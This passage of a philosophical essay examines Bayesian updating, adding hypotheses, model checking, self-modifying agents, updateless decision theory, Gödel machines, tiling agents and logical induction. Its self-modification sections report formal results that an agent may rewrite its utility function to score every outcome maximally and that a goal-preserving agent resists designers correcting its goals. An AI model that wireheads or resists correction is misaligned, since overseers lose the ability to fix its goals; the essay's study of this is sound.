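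### Adding a hypothesis later

An agent can add a new hypothesis when she thinks of it, instead of trying to name the unknown in advance. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate this with a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella with a paper strip. She assumes that a dish is infected with probability 1% if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. This result has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so if she started with equal credences, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then she thinks of a new hypothesis, that the strips might be contaminated.

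Ordinary conditionalization doesn't help her, because she had no credence in this hypothesis to update. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore add a second updating rule for new hypotheses, in a view they call open-minded Bayesianism. She begins with a catch-all hypothesis and gives it a positive prior without a definite value. When she thinks of the new hypothesis, she takes it out of the catch-all, decides what prior it should have had, and works out how probable it makes the evidence she already has. The ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities don't change. Contaminated strips would make five positive results certain. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

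An agent who adds a hypothesis calculates her new posterior from her new prior by ordinary Bayesian arithmetic. She goes beyond conditionalization when she decides to look for another hypothesis, chooses a prior for it after seeing the data, and rescales her other credences to make room. Wenmackers and Romeijn do not model the decision to look. They also accept that, because the catch-all has no definite probability, the agent's probabilities are all conditional on the truth being on her current list.

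Economists have a similar principle, which Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø named reverse Bayesianism. When conditionalization rules out some possibilities, it divides their probability among the rest, keeping the ratios between the remaining ones fixed. Reverse Bayesianism moves probability from the old possibilities to the new ones, and it also keeps the ratios between the old ones fixed.

The result depends heavily on what one counts as an old possibility. The inspector first asked whether the kitchen was careful or careless, and the tests made "careless" about three million times as probable as "careful". If the strips are contaminated, the tests are no evidence about the kitchen, so her credence that it is careful should go back to nearly a half. That changes the ratio between "careful" and "careless" enormously, but the ratio between "careful, with good strips" and "careless, with good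 strips" stays fixed. She hadn't drawn that distinction before she doubted the strips, so the rule doesn't determine which ratios she should keep until she has decided which assumptions her old hypotheses included.

In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2019) considers people who learn of a new possibility and receive evidence about it at the same time. Suppose a patient gives credence 1/2 to disease A, 1/4 to B and 1/4 to C. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants and that his tests rule out the second. Under Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, the patient first extends his old credences to the new possibilities and then conditionalizes. If he gives each variant 1/8, ruling out the second leaves him with 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C.

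The rule requires A to stay twice as probable as B, because the news doesn't count against any part of either. It lets his credence in C end up anywhere from just above zero to 1/4, depending on how he divides C between its variants. This division is the step that goes beyond conditionalization. When nobody becomes aware of anything new, Piermont's rule is the same as conditionalization.

Piermont's rule leaves much more open when the new evidence includes part, but not all, of every possibility the agent had considered. It then requires only that credences of zero stay at zero. Piermont calls such a discovery a paradigm shift and regards this freedom as appropriate. This resembles superconditioning, where almost any change fits some larger model, except that here the agent has to build the larger model herself before she can use it.

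### How much should old evidence count?

The inspector used her five test results twice, once to think of the new hypothesis and again to support it. That looks reasonable in her case, but Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an agent who always does this may never learn the truth, even after she has thought of the true hypothesis.

Suppose a coin is fair and the agent already has this hypothesis. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes that the tosses were bound to fall exactly as they did and that the next one will be heads with probability 0.9. The fair-coin hypothesis gave the record a probability of about one in a million, and the new one gives it 1. Even with a prior of 1/1000, the new hypothesis becomes about a thousand times as probable as the true one. It will soon fail, but by then somebody can propose another. Limiting the total prior available for new hypotheses doesn't help, because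 a longer record makes up for a smaller prior. Late hypotheses therefore receive too much probability here, whereas earlier philosophers had worried that they would receive too little to compete.

Sterkenburg and de Heide take their remedy from machine learning theory. When the agent adds a hypothesis, she treats it as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as she did. Its posterior then equals its prior, and only new data can raise its probability. If she also draws all the priors for new hypotheses from a limited reserve, then once she has the true hypothesis, her predictions for the next outcome approach the true probabilities with probability 1.

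This protects her from hypotheses made up to fit the record, but it would have made the inspector slow to suspect contaminated strips. With a prior of 1/3 for contamination, she would have stayed at 1/3 after five positive tests, and a sixth would have raised her probability only to about 0.71. Yet contamination is an ordinary fault that she could have thought of before lunch, and nobody tailored that hypothesis to the results. A sensible person would treat it differently from the story about the 20 tosses, but neither updating rule distinguishes between them.

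An agent who adds hypotheses also loses some coherence over time. Her credence in an event after seeing certain data may differ from her earlier credence conditional on those data, because she may have added hypotheses in the meantime. A bookmaker would find it hard to exploit this with a Dutch book, since the agent can't foresee how hypotheses she hasn't thought of yet will change her credences.

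### Checking the model

Someone still has to notice when the list of hypotheses needs changing. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that working statisticians do this by checking their models against data and revising them, and that both activities fall outside Bayesian confirmation theory. They think the most successful Bayesian statistics works by proposing a model, deriving its consequences and testing them. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) traces this view partly to Karl Popper, who held that science progresses when scientists try to refute their own theories.

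The fair coin shows why the agent needs to check whether her hypotheses fit the data. Suppose that 1,000 tosses produce 510 heads. If she considers only 1/3 and 2/3 as the chance of heads, she now has odds of about a million to one in favour of 2/3. But if the chance were 2/3, the expected number of heads would be about 667, with a standard deviation of about 15, so 510 is more than ten standard deviations too low. She can discover this mismatch by simulating 1,000 tosses with a 2/3 chance of heads and comparing them with the real ones. Conditionalization can't reveal that both hypotheses are bad, because it only compares them with each other.

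A Bayesian may reply that the agent should have had a richer model, in which the check would have been one more comparison between hypotheses. Such a model would have handled this failure, but she would then need another check for the richer model's failures, since by Putnam's argument no model she can compute includes everything.

Model checks can also miss a misfit. If ten coin tosses alternate between heads and tails, an agent who counts only heads will find five, the number expected from a fair coin, and see nothing wrong. She has to choose which features of the data to examine and how much misfit to tolerate. If she finds too much, she must also decide whether to replace the model or attribute the misfit to chance, and the model she is checking gives her no credences to guide that decision.

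## Adopting a new rule as self-modification

An agent who finds that her model fits the data badly has to decide what to do about it, and Bayesians make decisions by choosing the option with the highest expected utility. On this view, adopting a new updating rule is an act of self-modification, which she should compare with her other options in the same way.

Standard models of rational choice leave no room for an agent to change its own updating rule. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that these models treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment, so it never has to reason about its own parts. People and computer programs are not separate in this way. A person can take a statistics course knowing that it will change how she forms beliefs, and a program may be able to edit its own code.

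### The option and how to judge it

Imagine a program that can only conditionalize. One of the actions open to it is "from now on, form beliefs by rule R". Let $R_w$ be the credences that R would give the program if w is the way the world turns out to be. As before, I is the penalty for inaccuracy. Write k(R) for the cost of running the rule and b(w, R) for any other benefit it brings. The value of adopting R is then

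$$V(R) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{adopt } R)\,\big[\,b(w,R) - k(R) - I(R_w, w)\,\big].$$

The probabilities in this formula are the program's present credences. (Some decision theorists would use the probability that w would come about if the program adopted R. In the examples below, this makes no difference.)

It matters that the program judges rules by its present credences. Suppose its credence in rain is 0.7, and one available rule would make it certain of rain. The rule's expected penalty is 0.3 when calculated with the present credence, compared with 0.21 for staying at 0.7. But it is zero, the lowest possible, when calculated with the credence the program would have afterwards. A program that judged rules by the credences they produce would therefore adopt any rule that made it certain, including the fortune-teller's.

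In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a similar result about goals. They compare three kinds of agent in a model where every action combines a move in the outside world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step.

- A hedonistic agent values each future by the utility function it will have by then. Its best plan is to switch to a function that gives every outcome the top score. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do this, and it no longer has any reason to play well.
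- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. It is therefore indifferent between a harmless change and one that ruins it.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how the new policy would act. If it starts with the best policy, it will only ever change to policies that do equally well by its original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches.

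The formula for V(R) is realistic in this sense. But the theorem doesn't settle whether a program will keep conditionalizing, because agents in this model can change only their policies or utility functions, and their beliefs about the environment are fixed in advance. A realistic agent that starts with the best policy also has nothing to gain by changing it.

### When the program keeps its rule

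Suppose that computation takes no resources, that the program's only goal is accuracy, and that what happens doesn't depend on which rule it uses. Then k and b are zero, P(w | adopt R) equals P(w), and the best rule is the one with the lowest expected penalty. Greaves and Wallace proved that this rule is conditionalization if the program's possible observations form a partition.

The program may choose differently if any of the three conditions fails.

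Computation usually takes time and resources. Suppose a weather program needs six hours to conditionalize properly and would then have an expected penalty of 0.15, while a rule of thumb takes a minute and has an expected penalty of 0.16. If the six-hour delay adds more than 0.01 to the penalty, the program should adopt the rule of thumb. If computation took no time or resources, the program would already know everything that follows from its information, so a new rule could not improve its beliefs by calculating something the old one had left out.

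The program may also care about things other than accuracy. If a sect pays $10,000 to anyone who adopts its founder's way of settling questions, the payment may be worth more to the program than the accuracy it would lose. (A bookmaker who knew about the deal could profit from the changes of credence it would bring, so the program should count those losses too, or stop betting.)

Lastly, the rule may affect the outcome. Suppose a footballer scores 60% of her penalty kicks when she bases her confidence on her record, but would score 80% if she made herself 80% confident before every kick. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under the first rule and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the second, so she should switch even if she cares only about accuracy. She would never reach an 80% record if she waited for one before becoming 80% confident.

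### A number that may be prime

In the weather example, the program had reason to settle for slightly worse beliefs to save computation. Limits on computation can also give it reason to expect another rule to produce better beliefs.

Suppose the program is considering a hundred-digit number with no prime factor below 400,000. About one in ten such numbers is prime, so its credence that this one is prime is 0.1. It can run a test that will report a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. The program considers the test calibrated, so it expects 99% of the numbers that receive 0.99 to be prime, and 1% of those that receive 0.01. The chance of a 0.99 report must then be about 9.2%, because 0.092 × 0.99 + 0.908 × 0.01 is about 0.1.

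If the program stays at 0.1, its expected Brier penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If it adopts whatever the test reports, its expected penalty is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099, whichever report it gets. By its own present credences, the program should adopt the test's report, although it can't predict with certainty what it will come to believe.

The general formula is simple. Let r be the test's report and p the program's present credence. A calibrated report of r has an expected penalty of r(1 − r), and the average value of r is p, so

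$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(1-r)\,] = p(1-p) - \mathrm{Var}(r).$$

The expected gain from using a calibrated procedure instead of the program's own credence equals the variance of the procedure's report. The expected gain is therefore never negative, and it is larger when the possible reports are more spread out. Here the variance is 0.0801, so the program should run the test if the cost is below that.

The program should stay at 0.1 until the report arrives. It defers completely to the test, and Elga notes that deferring in this way to one's own future self gives a version of the reflection principle, amended to handle loss of information.

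All of this depends on the test being calibrated. Suppose that it reports 0.99 for a fifth of such numbers, but only half of those are prime, and none of the others are. Adopting its reports would then have an expected penalty of about 0.098, which is worse than the 0.09 from keeping a credence of 0.1. The program could still learn from the test by interpreting its reports instead of deferring to them. If it moved to 0.5 when the test reports 0.99 and to 0 otherwise, its expected penalty would be 0.05.

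The program's credence of 0.1 already violates the axioms as Bayesians usually state them. The number is either necessarily prime or necessarily not prime, so a fully coherent agent would have credence 1 or 0. Whether the program could simply conditionalize on the test's output as ordinary evidence is disputed, but it has the same reason to run the test either way.

### Using a rule and endorsing it

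*Reflective Bayesianism* (Demski 2021) uses cases of this kind to distinguish a simple Bayesian, who reasons by the laws of probability and conditionalizes, from a reflective Bayesian, who also endorses doing so. (Demski uses "Bayesian" here to mean a dogmatic probabilist.) The distinction comes from logic. Mathematicians who work in set theory believe that its axioms are consistent, or they wouldn't use them, but the axioms can't prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent. Someone who uses a system may therefore need beliefs that go beyond it to justify using it.

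Demski considers what a simple Bayesian would have to believe to endorse her own method. His first candidate is the belief that her prior is the best possible. If she trusts a computation she has not yet run, such as an accurate factoring algorithm, that counts against this belief.

She might instead believe that nobody can gain information except by observing things. On this view, an expert could have better credences than hers, but she couldn't reach them by thinking. Demski finds no justification for this belief unless the agent has unlimited computing power. In the prime example, it would mean that running the test was pointless, which is plainly false.

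The agent gains much more by assuming realizability, because she will usually learn which hypothesis is true and then make the best decisions. As Demski says, she could still gain from computation, but the gains must be limited, since an agent with such hypotheses can already simulate the whole world.

A weaker assumption is that one of her hypotheses is the best of those she can state, even if none is true. Demski's counterexample is a fair coin whose observer considers only biases of 1/3 and 2/3. He says a simple Bayesian could prefer to settle at even odds between the two or, better still, to add a bias of 1/2 to her list.

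This example is less convincing than the prime test. The observer is certain that the coin has one of the two biases, and she expects to learn soon which. She therefore expects a long-run penalty of about 0.222 per toss from conditionalizing, compared with 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. By the formula for V(R), she should go on conditionalizing. But the coin is fair, so her penalty will exceed 0.25 by nearly as much as she expected it to fall below 0.25. She could prefer always predicting 0.5 only if she gave some credence to the coin being fair, and then conditionalizing would usually have been enough.

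Demski's last candidate is calibration. A Bayesian might argue that she must be calibrated, since she would correct herself if she thought she wasn't. Demski finds two mistakes in this argument. She can believe that her credences are off without knowing in which direction, and if she does correct them, the correction may itself be a non-Bayesian update. He grants that people can often improve their calibration by looking at a chart of their past forecasts, but adds that good calibration is computationally difficult in general.

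He concludes that a "Bayesian reasoner does not necessarily prefer to keep being a Bayesian reasoner." She may prefer a non-Bayesian update that turns her into a different Bayesian reasoner, with a better-informed prior. The prime test supports this conclusion if its output doesn't count as an observation. The argument depends mainly on denying that thinking is useless, because without that denial the other failures give a simple Bayesian no reason she could recognize for changing her updating rule.

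### Agents that don't update before they act

Some theorists hoped to design an agent that would never want to change itself. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action that, based on its prior, it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a problem called counterfactual mugging to explain why an agent might adopt a new rule. Omega, a being that can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once an ordinary agent has conditionalized on heads, paying only loses it $10, so it refuses. Before the toss, though, an agent that will pay expects ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, while one that will refuse expects nothing. An ordinary agent that foresaw the game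 would therefore give up to $45 to change itself into one that pays. An updateless agent pays without having to change itself.

This case violates the condition that the outcome must not depend on the agent's rule. But the rule here governs choices, not beliefs. An agent can be certain that the coin landed heads and still hand over $10.

In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski finds three mistakes in the argument that an updateless agent would never modify itself. The argument is that such an agent already does whatever is best according to its prior, so by that prior every other policy is at best equally good.

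What an agent will do can differ from what it expects itself to do, and its decision to commit in advance depends on the expectation. Suppose tomorrow's best action is worth $10, but the agent is only 60% sure that it will identify that action, and it expects to get nothing otherwise. Leaving the choice until tomorrow is then worth $6 to the agent, so if it can commit now to an action worth $8, it will, even if it would in fact have found the $10 action.

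The argument also confuses two kinds of expected value: the average someone would get by sampling many possible histories from the agent's prior, and the value the agent actually assigns to an action. These may differ if the agent hasn't worked out all the consequences of its prior.

Finally, the argument assumes that no other policy could use better information about the world. An agent may learn something useful by thinking longer, without observing anything, so an updateless agent can prefer to become one that thinks longer and ends up with a quite different policy.

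Demski and colleagues later looked for assumptions under which the conclusion does hold. For an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, they need only a fairness assumption, that its expected utility depends on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. The proof is short. For every policy that includes a self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. (It may still be indifferent.)

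They don't find this result very satisfying, because no realistic agent can plan its response to every situation in one calculation. An agent that chooses one response at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, the agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the chance that it presses red the other time is above 2/3, it will press red this time too.

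To show that such an agent has no reason to change itself, they have to assume that these problems don't arise, that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent knows its own decision procedure. They also have to assume that the agent expects its future choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it can now identify. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. This last assumption rules out the agent that preferred a guaranteed $8 to its own later judgment, and with it much of what made the original question difficult.

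They also note that the updateless approach is doubtful when the agent formed its prior with very little thought, because the commitments it would have made at the start may then be arbitrary. A later forum post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, argues more broadly that consistency, as a standard of rationality, can conflict with learning.

### Demanding a proof

An agent can be more cautious and refuse to change itself without a proof that the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program of this kind. It contains axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function u. While one part of the program deals with the world, another searches for rewrites of the code. The program carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

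$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the code as it is}).$$

The machine can change any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. If pressing one lever forever brings the greatest reward, the machine might delete its proof searcher to save time.

Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is worth more than waiting for a better one. This follows from the inequality because the value on the right is the value of leaving the code unchanged and continuing to search, which already includes every better rewrite the machine might find later.

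The machine only needs to prove which value is greater, not calculate either one. It could therefore adopt the prime test without knowing the test's result, if its axioms implied that the test was worth running. But the theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it takes its definition of value from them. If the axioms are wrong about the environment, a provably useful rewrite may do harm. Schmidhuber also acknowledges that the machine must reject any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove, and some true statements have no proof in its system.

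A related problem arises when the machine tries to hand over to a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which repeat like tiles. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that trusting a successor here means being able to prove that its conclusions will be true.

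Let T be the system in which both agents prove things, and write □A for "T proves A". Before it lets the successor act on its own proofs, the first agent wants to know that whatever T proves safe is safe. For each action, it needs to prove □A → A, where A says that the action is safe. Löb's theorem states that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box A \rightarrow A, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } A.$$

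So T can prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only if T can already prove that the action is safe. The first agent therefore can't give general approval to a successor that uses T. It would have to check every action itself or build a successor that uses a weaker system, and that successor would face the same problem with its own successor.

Even agents that require proofs can sometimes avoid the obstacle. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, describes agents that can approve similar successors when they can prove that their environment has certain properties. Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid it more simply. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The program with the prime test never needed a proof that the test's conclusions are true, since it expected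 one in a hundred to be wrong. However, an agent that estimates how good its later estimates will be needs credences about its own credences, and these raise other difficulties.

### Can old standards choose new ones?

A critic may say that none of these agents really changes its standards. The program adopted the prime test on the basis of its old credences and its old concern for accuracy, so on this view, following the new rule is just a way of following the old one.

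A rule can authorize its own replacement. A club that decides everything by simple majority can use that rule to require a two-thirds majority from then on, and a simple majority can't later reverse the change. Similarly, once a Bayesian agent has replaced its updating rule, the new rule determines its later credences, including its judgments about rules. If the new rule has a flaw the agent didn't foresee, the agent can no longer use the old rule to correct it.

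A dogmatic probabilist could become a radical one by adopting a new updating rule. Her view restricts how she may change her credences, but adopting a rule is an action, and she judges actions by expected utility. When she makes the choice, she knows that she will later change her mind in ways she now considers irrational.

An agent can have a practical reason for acquiring a habit but no reason to hold the beliefs it gives her. The program that took the sect's $10,000 was in this position, because the money isn't evidence for anything the founder taught. In the prime test, however, the program's credence that the number is prime, given a report of 0.99, was 0.99 before it ran the test, so its old credences support the new belief as well as the decision to acquire it. Huttegger shows that this connection is general, since one can derive versions of the reflection principle from the aim of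 minimizing expected inaccuracy.

The critic's objection is stronger for agents whose old standards are bad. The woman who used λ = 1000 expected her friend's method to do worse than hers, so she would never choose it by this route. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, describes the general situation, in which agents with different properties each want to keep the one they have. His main example is a utility function. Gandhi doesn't want to kill anyone, so he will refuse a pill that would make him want to.

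The same result holds in formal models. Schmidhuber's machine can replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise proves that an agent which judges changes by its present utility function won't choose to alter that function. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its goals. If an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it will want to become an agent that doesn't learn.

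Demski accepts that agents protect themselves from arbitrary changes of value, but he denies that they must oppose every change. An agent may think that its present standards are flawed and trust some process to improve them. The woman with the urn might let a statistician choose λ for her. She would then accept λ = 2 if he picked it, though she would reject it if choosing for herself. But if she trusts him completely, the average of the credences he might give her has to equal her present 0.54. Since every λ-method gives red at least 0.5 on this record, she can think there is at most about a 9% chance that he will pick her friend's method.

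## Belief change through thinking alone

The program with the hundred-digit number could improve its credence by running a test, without observing anything new about the outside world. People do the same whenever they work something out. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an example to distinguish logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty. You know which program a computer is running, but not what it will output. If the program's input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, thinking won't help you. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you can work out the output by thinking alone.

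### Nothing left to learn

The axioms of probability require an agent's credence in B to be at least as high as her credence in A whenever A implies B. Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If D is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent agent must be as sure of D as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If D is false, the same reasoning applies to not-D. Her credence in D must therefore be 1 or 0 before she calculates anything.

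A proof of D therefore can't change her mind about anything. If P(D) = 1, then for any H

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } D)}{P(D)} = P(H).$$

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. In his 1967 paper on the dynamic assumption, Hacking also tried to weaken the axioms to suit people who haven't worked everything out.

The betting arguments set the same excessive standard. Suppose a woman's credence in D is 0.1, and a bookmaker has calculated that the digit is a 7. He buys a $1 ticket on D from her for $0.10 and makes $0.90. Since D is true in every possible world, his profit is guaranteed, and by the usual definition he has made a Dutch book against her. Ellery Eells found this standard implausibly strong, because the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that his customer doesn't. Demski refused to count the profits of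 the bookmaker who has seen tomorrow's racing results as evidence of a fault in the customer, and this case is similar.

### Conditionalizing on the output

A defender of conditionalization can reply that a calculation is like any other instrument. The program runs its test, reads "0.99" and conditionalizes on that reading, as it would with a thermometer. Its credence that the number was prime started at 0.1. If it assigned a probability of 0.909 to a report of 0.99 for a prime and about 0.001 for a composite number, Bayes' theorem raises that credence to 0.99.

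But a coherent agent couldn't have started with a credence of 0.1, just as it couldn't have been unsure about D. The test's result also follows from its code and the number, so an agent that knew both would have been certain what result a properly working test would give. It could still wonder whether the hardware would fail, but the test was meant to reduce a different uncertainty. The reply's account of learning from a calculation therefore applies only to an agent that violates the axioms in their usual form.

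The defender could relax the axioms and require an agent to respect only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Her credences in D and not-D must still add up to 1, but she needn't know which is true. A set of sentences is propositionally consistent if this logic alone doesn't rule it out, although a longer proof may show that its members conflict. The agent can then learn from proofs. When she proves that A implies B, she rules out the possibility that A is true and B false, and she can conditionalize on that.

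Hacking and Paul Christiano proposed relaxing the requirement so that B must be at least as probable as A only after someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't determine what an agent's credences should be while she merely suspects a connection. A conditionalizer could treat setting those credences as the familiar problem of choosing a prior.

Demski wanted an account of this kind. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, he gives a reason like the one behind Greaves and Wallace's theorem, that whichever response to a proof looks best beforehand should still look best once the proof arrives. But he also found that updating on proofs can go badly wrong.

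### Leading a mathematician astray with true statements

Suppose A is a sentence that nobody can prove or disprove from the accepted axioms, and an agent gives it credence 0.5. Someone who wants to mislead her, whom Demski calls a troll, looks for a theorem B that she hasn't yet seen proved and to which she gives credence 0.5 on the supposition that A is true. He then shows her a proof that A implies B. Such a proof always exists, because a theorem follows from any assumption.

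If she conditionalizes, her new credence in A is

$$P(A \mid A \rightarrow B) = \frac{P(A)\,P(B \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(B \mid A) + P(\text{not-}A)}.$$

She has ruled out the cases in which A is true and B is false, which made up half of her credence in A. She has ruled out no cases in which A is false, so the odds in favour of A have halved and her credence in A is now 1/3. A second proof of the same kind lowers it to 1/5, and after ten it is about 0.001. The troll can then raise her credence in A to about 0.999, still using only true statements, by showing her twenty proofs that not-A implies various theorems.

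The troll can always find a suitable B if a computer can calculate her credences. If he couldn't, then on the supposition that A is true, she would give every theorem a credence above 0.5 and every disprovable sentence a credence below 0.5, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate theorems from disprovable sentences by calculating her credences, and would always give an answer. Logicians have shown that no program can do this. Her credences remain computable after each update, so the troll can always find another suitable B.

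Each step can look sensible on its own. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn account of the problem, compares such a step to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies that one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may reasonably become less confident in the axiom.

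Demski explains in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* that the troll stands for a bad order of proofs in the agent's own theorem-prover. Even without a real troll, an agent working alone could mislead herself by happening to look for the wrong proofs first. Demski also showed that conditionalizing on the fact that a sentence is provable, instead of on the sentence itself, doesn't help her.

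### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a way to block the troll while keeping conditionalization, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The agent imagines that Nature draws sentences at random from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive probability. Nature discards any sentence that is propositionally inconsistent with those already drawn, and announces the others one at a time. The agent's credence in a sentence is the probability that Nature will announce it sooner or later. When she sees a proof, she conditionalizes on the proposition that this sentence was the next announcement. (Schoenfield's improved rule for the radio listener works in a similar way.)

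As long as a sentence S remains undecided, Nature might announce S or not-S next. Her credence in S therefore always satisfies

$$\mu(S) \le P(S) \le 1 - \mu(\text{not-}S).$$

However many proofs the troll produces, he can't push her credence beyond these limits.

Her credences also converge. Some finite set of sentences is so large that Nature will almost certainly announce A or not-A before announcing any undecided sentence outside the set. Eventually she will have learned every logical relation among the set's members that she ever will. A later theorem connecting A to a sentence outside the set will then hardly affect her credence in A, because she expects Nature to settle A first. The credences she ends up with depend on which sentences she eventually sees proved, not on their order.

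So conditionalization can describe learning from proofs if the agent's credences need only be propositionally consistent. A drawback of Eisenstat's solution is that the agent always expects future announcements to come from the same fixed distribution, apart from those that earlier announcements rule out. In the discussion of the illustrated version, one participant compares the agent to someone who thinks a pile contains many red blocks as well as blue ones, sees one blue block after another selected from it, and never comes to expect that the next block will be blue.

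The limits on her credence are also loose for most sentences. Since the probabilities in μ add up to 1, at most a hundred sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. If A and not-A each have a probability of 0.001, the troll can still move her credence in A from 0.001 to 0.999. He can't do this forever, because her credences converge, but she can't tell whether he has finished. In *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski himself says that a different approach, logical induction, is still the gold standard for logical uncertainty.

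### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues begin with a slow source of proofs, which they call a deductive process. Each day it adds a finite number of sentences to a list of established results, much as a community of mathematicians might submit proofs to an official database. The agent announces its credence in every sentence each day, and these credences serve as prices. If its credence in a sentence is 0.7, anyone can buy or sell a ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if the sentence is true.

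Each trader is a program that sees the history of prices each day and decides how many tickets to buy or sell. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. This limit excludes bookmakers with much more computing power. Such a bookmaker might predict the agent's credences and profit from them, but that doesn't show that the agent has reasoned badly with the resources it has.

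Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day. After thirty days the trader has paid $15, and the established results don't yet rule out losing all of it. On the thirty-first day the sentence appears on the list. Every ticket is now worth $1, and the trader gains another $0.50 each day the price stays the same.

A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. These gains and losses come from valuing the trader's tickets in each world that is propositionally consistent with the results so far. An agent meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader that runs within the time limit exploits it.

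This standard is stricter than safety from a Dutch book in that it also rules out exploitation by traders who have no guaranteed profit in advance. But it lets the agent lose some money to any trader, which Dutch book safety does not, as long as the losses don't grow without limit.

A trader can also profit from tickets that never pay out. Suppose it buys ten tickets on one sentence at $0.20 each and ten on another at $0.30 each, paying $5 in all. Mathematicians then prove that at least one of the two sentences is true, although neither can be proved on its own. In every world consistent with that proof, the tickets are worth at least $10.

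### How the prices are set

The agent must choose prices that account for how the traders will respond to them. To make this possible, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices.

Suppose a trader would buy T(p) tickets on a sentence at price p, where a negative number means it sells. We can define a rule that replaces each price p with p + T(p), or with 0 if the sum is negative and 1 if it exceeds 1. This rule is a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, so it leaves at least one price unchanged. (Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees the same for any finite number of sentences at once.) At such a price, the trader either doesn't trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0, so it can't make a profit.

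The algorithm finds a price close enough to this one that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. So the trader's total gain over all days never exceeds $1.

The algorithm deals with every trader at once by combining them into a single firm. It lists the traders and includes the first n of them on day n. It runs a version of each trader with every whole-dollar budget, and reduces the orders so that no version can lose more than its budget. The version of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so the firm can never lose more than $2 in total. If any one trader could make unlimited gains at limited risk, the firm could too, since it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position. But the algorithm sets prices at which the firm gains at most $1, so no trader on the list can exploit the algorithm.

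### Why its credences settle down

The trolled mathematician's credence in A could rise and fall forever, as could the credences of the observer who considered only two false biases for a fair coin, but a logical inductor's credence in a sentence converges to a limit.

Suppose the probability fell below 0.3 infinitely often and rose above 0.7 infinitely often. A simple trader could repeatedly buy one ticket when the price was below $0.30 and sell it when the price next passed $0.70, making at least $0.40 each time. It never holds more than one ticket, so its losses stay below $0.30, while its profits grow without limit. No such trader can exist, so the swings must stop. The full proof uses a trader that buys and sells gradually, to satisfy the continuity requirement, and replaces 0.3 and 0.7 with any two different values.

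Demski's bookmaker used the same strategy against the coin's observer, but it didn't guarantee a profit. Here the risk of being left with a worthless ticket doesn't matter, because the trader would lose at most the price of one ticket.

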